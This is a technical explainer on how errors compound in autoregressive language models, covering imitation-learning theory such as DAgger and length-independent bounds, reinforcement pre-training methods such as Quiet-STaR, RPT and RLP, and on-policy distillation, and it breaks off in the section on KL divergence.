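An early mistake in a long answer can affect everything the model writes after it, but cross-entropy training measures errors one token at a time, in contexts taken from the data. People often argue that small errors per token must therefore ruin long answers. If a model gets each token wrong with probability 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has no errors with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, and a 5,000-token answer with probability 0.007.

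The calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk, whatever came before it, and that a single error ruins the answer. Neither assumption has to be true. If the same number of errors came in bursts of ten, about 90% of 1,000-token answers would have none. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors concentrate at a few decision points. This makes long answers more reliable only if the number of decision points grows more slowly than the text. Ten decisions with a 10% risk each leave 35% of answers free of errors, which is no better than with a uniform risk. But if the answer doubles in length and still contains ten decisions, the figure stays at 35%, whereas with a uniform risk it would fall to 14%.

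Whether an error is fatal depends on how the answer is judged. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that a single wrong token makes an answer fail if the output must match a target exactly, but in most language tasks an answer fails only when the reader can no longer work out the intended meaning.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error adds to the present risk, so that the risk at step $t$ is roughly $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. With $\bar q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.002$, it would rise from 0.1% at the first token to 0.7% at the thousandth. The paper doesn't fit $c$ to data, so these numbers are only an illustration. The share of answers without errors would still be 37%, because those answers never reach the riskier contexts, but the other 63%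 would contain more errors.

### The quadratic bound

Researchers call the mismatch between teacher forcing and the model's own writing exposure bias, and the resulting growth of errors error amplification. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical analysis for behaviour cloning. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner disagrees with the expert at a share $\varepsilon$ of the steps in the expert's own trajectories. Then

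$$\text{cost}(\text{learner}) \le \text{cost}(\text{expert}) + H^2 \varepsilon.$$

One factor of $H$ arises because the learner can make a mistake at any of the $H$ steps, so the probability that it leaves the expert's path at some point is at most $H\varepsilon$. The other arises because a learner that has left the path may incur the full cost at every remaining step. For $H = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 1,000, the highest possible total cost, so it guarantees nothing.

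A simple task shows that growth of this kind can really happen. Suppose a model has to write the same bit over and over, copying it each time from the previous position, and that it miscopies one time in a thousand. With teacher forcing it makes one mistake per 1,000 bits on average. When it writes alone, a miscopied bit becomes the next thing to copy, so the output stays wrong until a second slip happens to reverse the first. The expected number of wrong bits is

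$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

or 284 out of 1,000. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote this formula from an example by Kääriäinen (2006).

### DAgger

The same paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with behaviour cloning on the expert's trajectories. The learner then acts by itself, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in each context the learner reached. The learner retrains on the old data combined with these new labels, and the cycle repeats. In the theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $H$.

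The error rate $\varepsilon$ now refers to contexts that the learner itself produces, and the bound becomes

$$\text{cost}(\text{learner}) \le \text{cost}(\text{expert}) + u H \varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with length. If the expert can't recover, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is quadratic again. A language model can't delete a token, but an expert could continue a faulty calculation with a correction, so a wrong intermediate result is often recoverable when only the final answer counts.

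In the copying task, an expert who remembers the original bit corrects a mistake at the next position, so $u = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound limits the learner to one mistake instead of 284. But the learner can reach that error rate only if it looks further back than the last bit. If it sees only that bit, it can't learn to tell a miscopied 1 from a correct 1, however many labels it gets.

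DAgger also needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training, and the benefit varies. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) tried it with three kinds of expert. It helped substantially when the expert knew the future, because that expert's own trajectories looked unlike the situations the learner later met. With two experts who lacked this knowledge, the gains were marginal, and for one of them training took more than twice as long. (For language models, the expert can be another model, as in on-policy distillation.)

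### A bound without the length

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the difference between DAgger and imitation from fixed recordings disappears if one analyses whole trajectories instead of single steps. The quadratic bound had made imitation from fixed recordings look inherently worse.

The reason is easiest to see with deterministic policies. Suppose one of a million candidates is the expert, and training keeps a candidate only if it agrees with the expert at every step of 10,000 recorded trajectories. A candidate that departs from the expert at some step in at least 0.17% of trajectories passes this test with probability at most $0.9983^{10{,}000}$, or about 4 in 100 million. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any such candidate passes is therefore below 5%. So with 95% confidence, the chosen policy departs from the expert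 in fewer than 0.17% of trajectories.

This argument does not depend on the length of the trajectories. A longer trajectory gives the learner more chances to go wrong, but it also makes a bad candidate easier to detect in training. With 1,000 steps per trajectory, the surviving policy leaves the path fewer than two times per million steps. The worry about a 0.1% error rate per token assumed that the rate was fixed, but here it falls as the training trajectories get longer.

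The probability that the learner ever departs from the expert is the same whether we measure it on the learner's contexts or the expert's, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. Foster and colleagues call this perhaps the most critical step of their proof.

Their general theorem also covers random policies. It measures how far apart two distributions over complete trajectories lie by the squared Hellinger distance,

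$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same trajectory. Because the token losses add up, cross-entropy training is maximum-likelihood estimation for whole trajectories. If the expert is among $K$ candidates and training finds the one with the lowest loss on $n$ trajectories, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

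$$D^2(\text{learner}, \text{expert}) \le \frac{2 \ln (K/\delta)}{n}.$$

Rohatgi and colleagues note that, for any score between 0 and 1, the learner's average is at most $D$ below the expert's. With a million candidates, 10,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, as before, $\ln(10^6/0.05) = 16.8$ and the squared distance is at most 0.0034, so the learner's average score is at most $\sqrt{0.0034} = 0.058$ below the expert's. This bound is the same whether answers have 100 tokens or 100,000. For a deterministic expert, a sharper version of the theorem lowers it to 0.014.

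A million candidates is very few for a neural network. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ settings, whose natural logarithm is about 11 billion, so the bound would be vacuous without over 20 billion trajectories. Finer ways of counting candidates give smaller numbers for some simple models. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error depends on length, but not for predicting the accuracy of a particular language model.

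### Sparse and dense rewards

Foster and colleagues work out what the theorem implies for sparse and dense rewards. The learner never sees the reward, which is used only to measure how much worse the learner does than the expert. With sparse rewards, such as a single mark for the final answer, the total stays between 0 and a fixed $R$ however long the trajectory is. With dense rewards, each step can earn up to 1, so the total can reach $H$. The table gives upper bounds on the lost reward, omitting constants.

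| Setting | Sparse rewards | Dense rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, parameters shared between steps | $R \ln K / n$ | $H \ln K / n$ |
| Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | $H R \ln K / n$ | $H^2 \ln K / n$ |
| Random expert, parameters shared between steps | $R \sqrt{\ln K / n}$ | $H \sqrt{\ln K / n}$ |

In the middle row, $K$ is the number of candidates for a single step. There are $K^H$ ways to combine them, and the logarithm turns the exponent into an extra factor of $H$. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so the other two rows describe it better. In those rows, the loss as a share of the highest possible reward doesn't depend on length, whether rewards are sparse or dense.

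Because of the square root in the last row, the number of trajectories needed to keep the lost reward below a fixed amount under dense rewards grows with $H^2$ when the expert is random, but only with $H$ when it is deterministic. If no single action can change the expected later reward by more than a constant, linear growth is enough for a random expert too.

These bounds leave DAgger less room to improve on imitation from fixed recordings than the older theory suggested. Foster and colleagues prove that when policies share parameters between steps, there are tasks on which no method can beat the bounds by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the expert during training. Querying can still help on particular tasks. In one of their constructions, the expert's first action follows a complicated random distribution, but the second action can make up for any first one. A learner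 with fixed recordings has to imitate the complicated step, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the easy correction. In another, the expert's action in a state it never visits would reveal which expert it is, so a learner that goes to that state and queries the expert needs very few trajectories. DAgger itself doesn't explore in this way.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Foster and colleagues trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an agent for the Atari game Beamrider. They used trajectories of 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert. For a given number of trajectories, the robot imitator's loss hardly changed with length, and the Beamrider imitator did slightly better on longer trajectories.

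Their language task gave a different result. A small transformer in the style of GPT-2 had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and its error increased with length. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings need a more complex policy, which raises $\ln K$. As evidence, they show that the size of the expert's weights grew with length. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the size of the weights is only a rough measure of complexity. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the log loss is better than other losses. Training with squared error worked about as well on the robot and on a simple driving task.

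### When the model can't represent the expert

So far the expert has been one of the candidates. A language model trained on human writing, or on the output of a much larger model, probably can't match its source exactly. Statisticians call this misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much it costs by comparing the trained model with the best candidate available:

$$D^2(\text{learner}, \text{expert}) \le C \cdot \min_{\text{candidates}} D^2(\text{candidate}, \text{expert}) + \text{sampling error}.$$

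With the log loss, the factor $C$ can grow in proportion to $H$, and more data doesn't prevent this. Suppose the best candidate's squared distance from the expert is 0.0001, which puts its score within 0.01 of the expert's. At 1,000 tokens, the trained model's squared distance can be of the order of 0.1, which allows its score to fall short of the expert's by about 0.3.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that an expert always answers questions correctly and, in 1% of its texts, adds a fixed listing of 1,000 tokens. There are two candidates, which both know how often the listing appears:

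- Model A always answers correctly but gives each token of the listing a probability of only 0.5.
- Model B reproduces the listing perfectly but gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01.

Model A is nearly as good as the expert, since it can go wrong in only 1% of texts. But its average loss is $0.01 \times 1{,}000 \times \ln 2 = 6.9$, while model B's is $\ln 100 = 4.6$, so cross-entropy training picks model B, which is almost always wrong. With a listing of 100 tokens, model A's loss would be 0.69 and training would pick model A. With a listing of 10,000 tokens, training would pick model B even if only 0.07% of texts contained one. The loss on a rare text grows with its length, whereas a score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 1 on any text.

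One remedy is to limit how much a single trajectory can affect the result. Rohatgi and colleagues use the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares candidates in pairs. For each trajectory, it divides the probability under one candidate by the probability under the other and passes the ratio through a function whose values stay between −1 and 1. In the example, a text without the listing contributes −0.82, which favours model A, and a text with the listing contributes about +1, which favours model B. The average is −0.80, so the method picks model A. They prove that the method keeps $C$ constant at any length using only fixed recordings, so the data contain enough information to avoid error amplification.

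The ρ-estimator applies its function to the whole trajectory's ratio, so its loss isn't a sum over tokens. A second theorem shows why this is essential. It covers every method that chooses the prediction for each position using only the expert's behaviour up to that position, which includes minimising any loss summed over tokens when each position has its own parameters. On some tasks, all such methods incur a factor proportional to $H$, even with unlimited data and computing power.

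The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. In the task used to prove it, the best candidate's squared distance is $2^{-H}$, so at 30 tokens even a thirtyfold increase leaves an error of only about 3 in 100 million. The theorem also assumes separate parameters for each position, which a transformer doesn't have. The danger is greater for the log loss itself, and it arises in models A and B without either condition.

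The ρ-estimator is impractical for large models because it has to search over pairs of candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues ask whether an efficient method could do as well. They study a simple class of models that apply a softmax to fixed features of the text, for which cross-entropy training is fast. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep $C$ constant, or even below certain functions that grow more slowly than any power of $H$, if learning parity from examples with some wrong answers is hard, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. This is a limit on computation, unlike the barrier for losses summed over tokens.

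When the vocabulary has two tokens, an algorithm that learns blocks of $k$ tokens together reduces the factor from $H$ to $H/k$. It runs in polynomial time when $k$ is fixed, but the running time rises steeply with $k$. No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor such as $\sqrt H$.

How far interaction with the expert could help is also an open question, although related work gives some grounds for hope. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that use inverse reinforcement learning, trying out actions and improving their policy by local search. It proves that such methods avoid compounding errors under a condition on the available policies. It also finds that a learner should practise in situations beyond those the expert encounters. For example, a learner that can't walk a tightrope as well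 as the expert should also practise in places it can reach by a safer route.

### A different measure of error

How fast errors grow also depends on how one measures them. A candidate that disagrees with the expert at 0.1% of steps may disagree at least once in 63% of 1,000-step trajectories. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) defines misspecification for deterministic policies using the fraction of trajectories that contain a disagreement, so the starting error already includes the effect of length.

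In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) reply to Rohatgi and colleagues by replacing the Hellinger distance with the KL divergence between whole sequences. This divergence is exactly the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the expert's contexts, and cross-entropy training minimises it. They prove that the factor $C$ can be arbitrarily close to 1 if the log-ratio between the expert's and a candidate's probability for a token never exceeds a constant. They conclude that the growth of $C$ with sequence length is an artefact of the Hellinger distance.

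The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't ensure a good score. In the example with the listing, the KL divergence from the expert is 6.9 for model A and 4.6 for model B. Training is right to choose model B by this measure, yet the user still gets a wrong answer 99% of the time. Xu and colleagues convert their bound into a guarantee for scores between 0 and 1 by taking the square root of half the divergence. For model B this gives 1.5, which is uninformative because two such scores can never differ by more than 1.

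The best candidate's own divergence also usually grows with the length of the sequence. At 0.001 per token, it reaches 1 after 1,000 tokens, which allows a loss of 0.71 in the score. The sampling error grows in proportion to $H$ as well, even for models that share parameters between positions, and Xu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. They still prefer length to affect the sampling error rather than the factor $C$, because more data reduces only the sampling error.

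### Learning from an expert who makes mistakes

The bound that does not include the sequence length guarantees only that the learner will match the expert, including the expert's mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the case where the learner should instead match the expert's intended behaviour. At each step, their expert follows a good policy with probability $1 - \eta$ and a corrupted one with probability $\eta$.

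With fixed recordings, the number of trajectories needed can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. Over 1,000 steps, a slip rate of 0.1% can multiply that number by about 2.7, and a rate of 1% can multiply it by over 20,000. The original calculation about multiplying errors thus applies to the teacher's slips. At 1% per step, only 0.004% of recordings contain no slips, and the others may not show how to act in the later contexts of a good trajectory.

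If the expert labels contexts that the learner reaches, a slip by the expert makes one label wrong but doesn't change the next context. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories needed in this setting grows only polynomially with length, and in some cases not at all. For deterministic experts, this holds even if the learner doesn't know how often the expert slips, as long as the slips are not too frequent or too concentrated on one wrong action.

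They tested this on a small transformer that added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. The expert had a 20% chance of error at each token and wrote random tokens after its first error. Behaviour cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. In their own method, the learner always takes its most probable token, and the expert is then queried on the resulting contexts. This reached perfect accuracy. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the learner samples its tokens, also failed. With an expert that made no errors, behaviour cloning learned fastest, as the theorem by Foster and colleagues would suggest.

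On the word problems of GSM8K, however, every method that used the learner's own contexts clearly beat behaviour cloning, even without added noise. The learner had 270 million parameters and the teacher 1 billion, so the learner probably couldn't represent the teacher's policy. The teacher's ordinary answers were also right only 60% of the time. Either fact could explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't show which one does.

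## Reinforcement pre-training: reasoning before each predicted token

Most text leaves out the reasoning behind it. A textbook may jump from an equation to its solution, and a model trained with cross-entropy then has to predict the solution directly from the equation. The parity problem showed how hard such jumps can be, but some of its training texts included worked steps. Reinforcement pre-training tries to teach a model to write useful steps from text that contains none. The model reads a context from an ordinary document, writes some reasoning and predicts what comes next. The reward comes from comparing this prediction with the document's true continuation, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers.

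### Quiet-STaR

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extended the STaR method from sets of questions to web text. It trains Mistral 7B to write several short thoughts after every token of a document. A thought gets a high reward if it makes the next few true tokens more probable than the average thought at that position does. REINFORCE then makes the better thoughts more likely, while the ordinary cross-entropy loss continues to train the predictions. A small extra network sets how much each prediction relies on the thought, because untrained thoughts make predictions worse overall.

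Training on mathematical web pages raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 5.9% to 10.9%, and its accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 36.3% to 47.2%. Training on more varied web text raised them less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Thoughts barely improved the prediction of an average token and helped mainly with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, a model that already predicted text perfectly would gain nothing from thinking, so the method can only help with predictions that are too hard for a real network to make directly.

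The model also has to write many tokens for each one it predicts. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) shortens the thoughts in stages until the model predicts without them.

### A mark for the right token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft Research, introduced the name reinforcement pre-training (RPT) for a version with long reasoning and a reward of 1 or 0. Their text came from OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. Training works as follows:

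1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reads the text and measures the entropy of its own prediction at each position. The software drops positions with low entropy, where the next token is easy to guess.
2. At each remaining position, the 14-billion-parameter model receives the preceding text and writes eight responses, each consisting of reasoning and a final prediction.
3. A program gives a prediction 1 if it exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. A prediction may cover several tokens.
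4. GRPO uses the eight rewards to update the model.

The main run had 1,000 steps of 256 contexts each, or 256,000 contexts in total. For these, the model generated about two million responses of up to 8,000 tokens each. A single update in ordinary pre-training often covers more than 256,000 predicted tokens. Dong and colleagues also tried other rewards, such as partial credit for a wrong token that the model thought probable, and found little difference.

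The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly in 200 held-out OmniMATH samples. The columns use entropy thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with reasoning | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, with reasoning | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The rise from 3.3% to 45.1% comes mostly from the model learning an unfamiliar task. In a separate test, rewording the prompt alone doubled the starting model's accuracy, from 3.0% to 6.0%. The gain over direct prediction is 3 to 4 points, and it requires the model to reason at length before each prediction.

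RPT also raised accuracy on general benchmarks when the model reasoned before answering, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA. After further reinforcement learning on 256 questions with checkable answers, the RPT model scored 58.3% on 200 test questions and the original model 52.7%. A third model, trained on the same text with cross-entropy, scored 13.0%. Its accuracy had fallen from 51.2% to 10.7% before the reinforcement learning, presumably because the solutions in that text contain none of the long reasoning that the starting model relied on. This baseline shows that cross-entropy training can damage a reasoning model, but not whether RPT beats ordinary pre-training on a model that doesn't rely on long reasoning. The experiments also include no baseline trained with as much compute as RPT.

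### The gain in log-probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a project led by NVIDIA, return to log-probabilities. For a context $s$, a line of reasoning $c$ and the true next token $a^*$, the reward is

$$r(c) = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, c) - \log \bar\pi(a^* \mid s).$$

The baseline $\bar\pi$ predicts the token without reasoning. Its parameters are a running average of the trained model's parameters, and each update contributes 0.1% to that average. The software can read the probability of $a^*$ directly, so the model doesn't have to sample a prediction.

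Take the context "The capital of Australia is" again, and suppose that the baseline gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1. The model writes two lines of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Probability of "Canberra" | Chance of earning 1 in RPT | Reward in RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital was purpose-built between two rival cities | 0.8 | 80% | ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 |
| The capital is probably the best-known city | 0.05 | 5% | ln(0.05/0.1) = −0.69 |

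If the model draws one prediction after each line, RPT gives both the same mark 23% of the time, and the pair then teaches it nothing. RLP always separates them. The difference matters more for improbable tokens. Reasoning that raises a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 2.30 in RLP, but eight RPT responses with that reasoning would contain a correct prediction only 8% of the time. (The two rewards also favour different final predictions, as with "big" and "large".)

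The paper's central proposition concerns the average reward when the true token varies, as it does in the data. If $p^*$ is the distribution of the next token in the data and $\text{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_a p(a) \log q(a)$ is the cross-entropy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a^* \sim p^*}[r(c)] = \text{CE}\big(p^*, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) - \text{CE}\big(p^*, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, c)\big).$$

This follows from the definitions, because cross-entropy is the average of minus the log-probability. Suppose the next word in the data is "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40%, while the baseline predicts 50/50. Reasoning that leads to a 60/40 prediction gets a reward of $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$ when the next word is "big" and $\ln(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$ when it is "large". The average is 0.02, which is also the fall in cross-entropy, from 0.693 to 0.673. Reasoning that put 99% on "big" would get 0.68 or −3.91, an average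 of −1.15, so overconfidence lowers the average reward. The reward averaged over all positions in a text equals the reduction in loss per token.

Subtracting the baseline makes the reward easy to interpret but has no effect on training. For each context, the model writes 16 lines of reasoning, and the algorithm subtracts their average reward from each reward. The baseline's log-probability is the same for all 16, so it cancels. In the Canberra example, the rewards of 2.08 and −0.69 are 1.39 above and below their average, and the plain log-probabilities of −0.22 and −3.00 are also 1.39 above and below theirs. RLP therefore ranks lines of reasoning against one another, much as Quiet-STaR does, and the update doesn't depend on whether they make the next token more or less likely than it would be without reasoning.

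Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit the moving baseline with keeping training stable. They report an average benchmark score of 39.5 when each update contributes 0.1% to the baseline and 38.8 when it contributes 1%. Since the published update rule doesn't depend on this setting, the difference is probably noise between runs.

### What the text supervises

The exact gradient of the expected log-probability separates the supervised part of this training from the rest. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, give it in a form that they credit to Tang and colleagues:

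$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, c)\big] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, c)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(c \mid s) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, c)\big].$$

The term with $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(c \mid s)$ is a policy gradient on the reasoning. The data contain no correct reasoning to copy, so the model has to try several lines of reasoning and learn from how they affect the prediction. The term with $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, c)$ is ordinary cross-entropy training on the true token, with the reasoning added to the context. The data supply both the token and the original context.

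If the model writes no reasoning, the policy gradient drops out of the formula, leaving exactly next-token training. RLP as Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran it would not train the model at all without reasoning, because it treats the log-probability as a fixed number, updates the model only through the reasoning tokens and includes no next-token loss. RPT without reasoning would reward the model for sampling the right token, which on average is next-token training with the weighting of dynamic fine-tuning.

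Hatamizadeh and colleagues call their reward dense because every position in a text can have one, but it is sparse within the reasoning, where up to 2,048 tokens share a single reward. Only those tokens receive credit, because the context before them comes from the document, as in teacher forcing.

### Compute and baselines

Applying RLP at every position would take an enormous amount of compute, so the team applied it at one random token per document. Even so, a training step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths and science benchmarks after further training on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning problems. The team estimated that cross-entropy training on 6 billion tokens used as much compute as RLP on 170 million.

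| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

RLP also reached 42.1 when trained on ordinary web pages, so it doesn't depend on text written to teach reasoning. Its lead over cross-entropy may be overstated, however, because the baseline looks weak. The baseline used batches of 6 million tokens, which gives only about 28 updates on 170 million tokens, compared with 200 for RLP. Its peak learning rate of one millionth is also low for ordinary pre-training.

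Some of the gain may come from learning to reason at length before answering, which later training would teach anyway. When the reasoning was limited to 64 tokens, the average score fell to 11.5, far below that of the untrained model. RLP's lead also narrowed after post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning followed by reinforcement learning on maths problems. In a separate experiment with a billion tokens of general pre-training text, the 1.7-billion-parameter RLP model led a counterpart trained with cross-entropy by 5.2 points before post-training and 2.6 points after.

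RLP raised the average score of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a larger model, from 42.8 to 61.3, but this 18.5-point lead shrank to 2.8 points after post-training. When the models sampled their answers to the science questions, the one without RLP scored higher after post-training, 66.9 to 64.8. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding, but in these results post-training reduced the average gain without eliminating it.

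RLP's developers also criticise RPT for its sparse reward, its need for a second model to select tokens and its reliance on a starting model that could already reason. In their comparison on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with equal numbers of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.9 and RPT 35.7. On OmniMATH, where RPT received rewards on many more tokens, the gap was smaller, with RLP at 43.4 and RPT at 41.7. Both tests started from a base model, which is a harder start for RPT than the reasoning model its developers used.

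*LoopRPT* (2026) addresses the overhead of writing out the reasoning by applying reinforcement pre-training to models that process their hidden states several times before predicting a token. These models can do extra computation without writing anything.

### Longer targets

Predicting one token often means guessing at wording or layout. In one RPT example, the model works through the geometry of two circles, concludes that the next token is a space and then writes the word "space" dozens of times. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model predict the next sentence instead. A second language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the start of the true continuation. In some tasks, the model predicts a sentence hidden in the middle of a passage from the text on both sides.

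This method first needs supervised fine-tuning so that the model can follow the instructions. After that, it raised Qwen3-4B from 59.7 to 64.8 on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6 to 27.2 on the 2024 AIME. When the models with and without this training both had further reinforcement learning on maths, the AIME lead shrank from 6.6 points to 2.3. These comparisons don't include a model trained on the same text with cross-entropy, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra text.

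*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) objects that ordinary text can continue in many ways, so matching the document's continuation is only a proxy for good reasoning. A judge that compares meanings accepts other wordings but still rejects a sensible continuation that makes a different point. Log-probability rewards handle multiple valid continuations better, as the example with "big" and "large" showed.

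Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, drop the requirement to match the document. In their pre-training method, a strong model judges several 128-token continuations, including the original, a rewritten version and attempts by the model being trained. This improved the factual accuracy of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by 36% relative to ordinary pre-training. However, the reward comes from the judge's assessments, and the method needs a well-trained model before it can start.

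### Where the reasoning disappears

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested similar rewards in fine-tuning, where the target is a complete reference answer. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on short maths answers and on long texts. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on the MATH benchmark. Lower perplexity means the model gave the correct answers more probability.

| Training | Accuracy, most probable tokens | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity |
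|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability of the answer as reward | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Log-probability as reward | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| SFT without reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Reasoning helps here. A log-probability reward gives about the same accuracy as a 0/1 reward when the model always takes its most probable token, but lower accuracy when the model samples, because training with the log-probability reward leaves some probability on other answers.

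On long mathematical proofs, the same log-probability reward caused the reasoning to shrink from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The model's perplexity was then 3.04, the same as with SFT. When the reward was the probability itself, the model learned nothing, because the chance of reproducing a long proof word for word is almost zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with better predictions at the start of training, which explains why the reasoning began to shrink. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the predictions worse.

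This result is a reason for caution about reinforcement pre-training, because ordinary documents resemble long proofs more than short maths answers. It isn't conclusive, for two reasons. The reward covered a whole proof, whereas RLP's reward covers one token. And when Tang and colleagues trained with a related reward for about ten times as long, their model eventually did better than SFT on long answers.

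### How early to start

Two studies examined how much ordinary pre-training a model needs before reinforcement learning can help, although both used tasks with checkable outcomes instead of rewards from unlabelled text. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that a model with 1 billion parameters could benefit from reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 2% to 18%, but some runs with different random seeds failed to improve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, in chess, reinforcement learning produced limited gains in weakly pre-trained models, and that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute.

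Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a 12-billion-parameter model after 4 trillion of its 20 trillion pre-training tokens. The average maths score rose from 21.9 to 50.1, while the average science score rose only from 8.5 to 10.1.

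## On-policy distillation: a teacher scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes text, and a stronger model, called the teacher, scores each token. A document supplies only one continuation to compare a prediction with, but the teacher can give a probability to any token in any context, including contexts that appear in no document.

Ordinary distillation instead trains the student with cross-entropy on text that the teacher generated, which leads to the exposure bias that DAgger was designed to reduce.

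### Four steps and three tokens

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version that changes only a few lines of an existing reinforcement learning program:

1. The software loads the teacher, whose parameters stay fixed.
2. The student samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the log-probability of each token.
3. The teacher processes the finished answers in one pass, which gives its log-probability for each of the same tokens. The teacher writes nothing itself.
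4. The software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's, uses the difference as the token's advantage, and makes a policy-gradient update.

The reward for token $t$ is therefore

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. It is positive if the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does.

Suppose the student answers "What is 3 × 4 + 5?" using the wrong order of operations. As before, each line counts as one token, and a third line now states the result. The teacher's probabilities are made up for illustration.

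| Line | Student | Teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 | 0.40 | 0.02 | ln(0.02/0.40) = −3.00 |
| 3 × 9 = 27 | 0.90 | 0.95 | ln(0.95/0.90) = +0.05 |
| Answer: 27 | 0.95 | 0.99 | ln(0.99/0.95) = +0.04 |

A checker would penalize all three lines equally, but the teacher's scores put the whole penalty on the line with the mistake. The wrong result gets a small positive reward because it naturally follows "3 × 9 = 27".

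Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a student model's real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer. This feedback is precise, but it measures how likely the text is under the teacher, which can differ from how correct the text is.

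### Two directions of KL divergence

Averaged over the student's tokens, the reward is minus the reverse KL divergence. The forward divergence swaps the two models:

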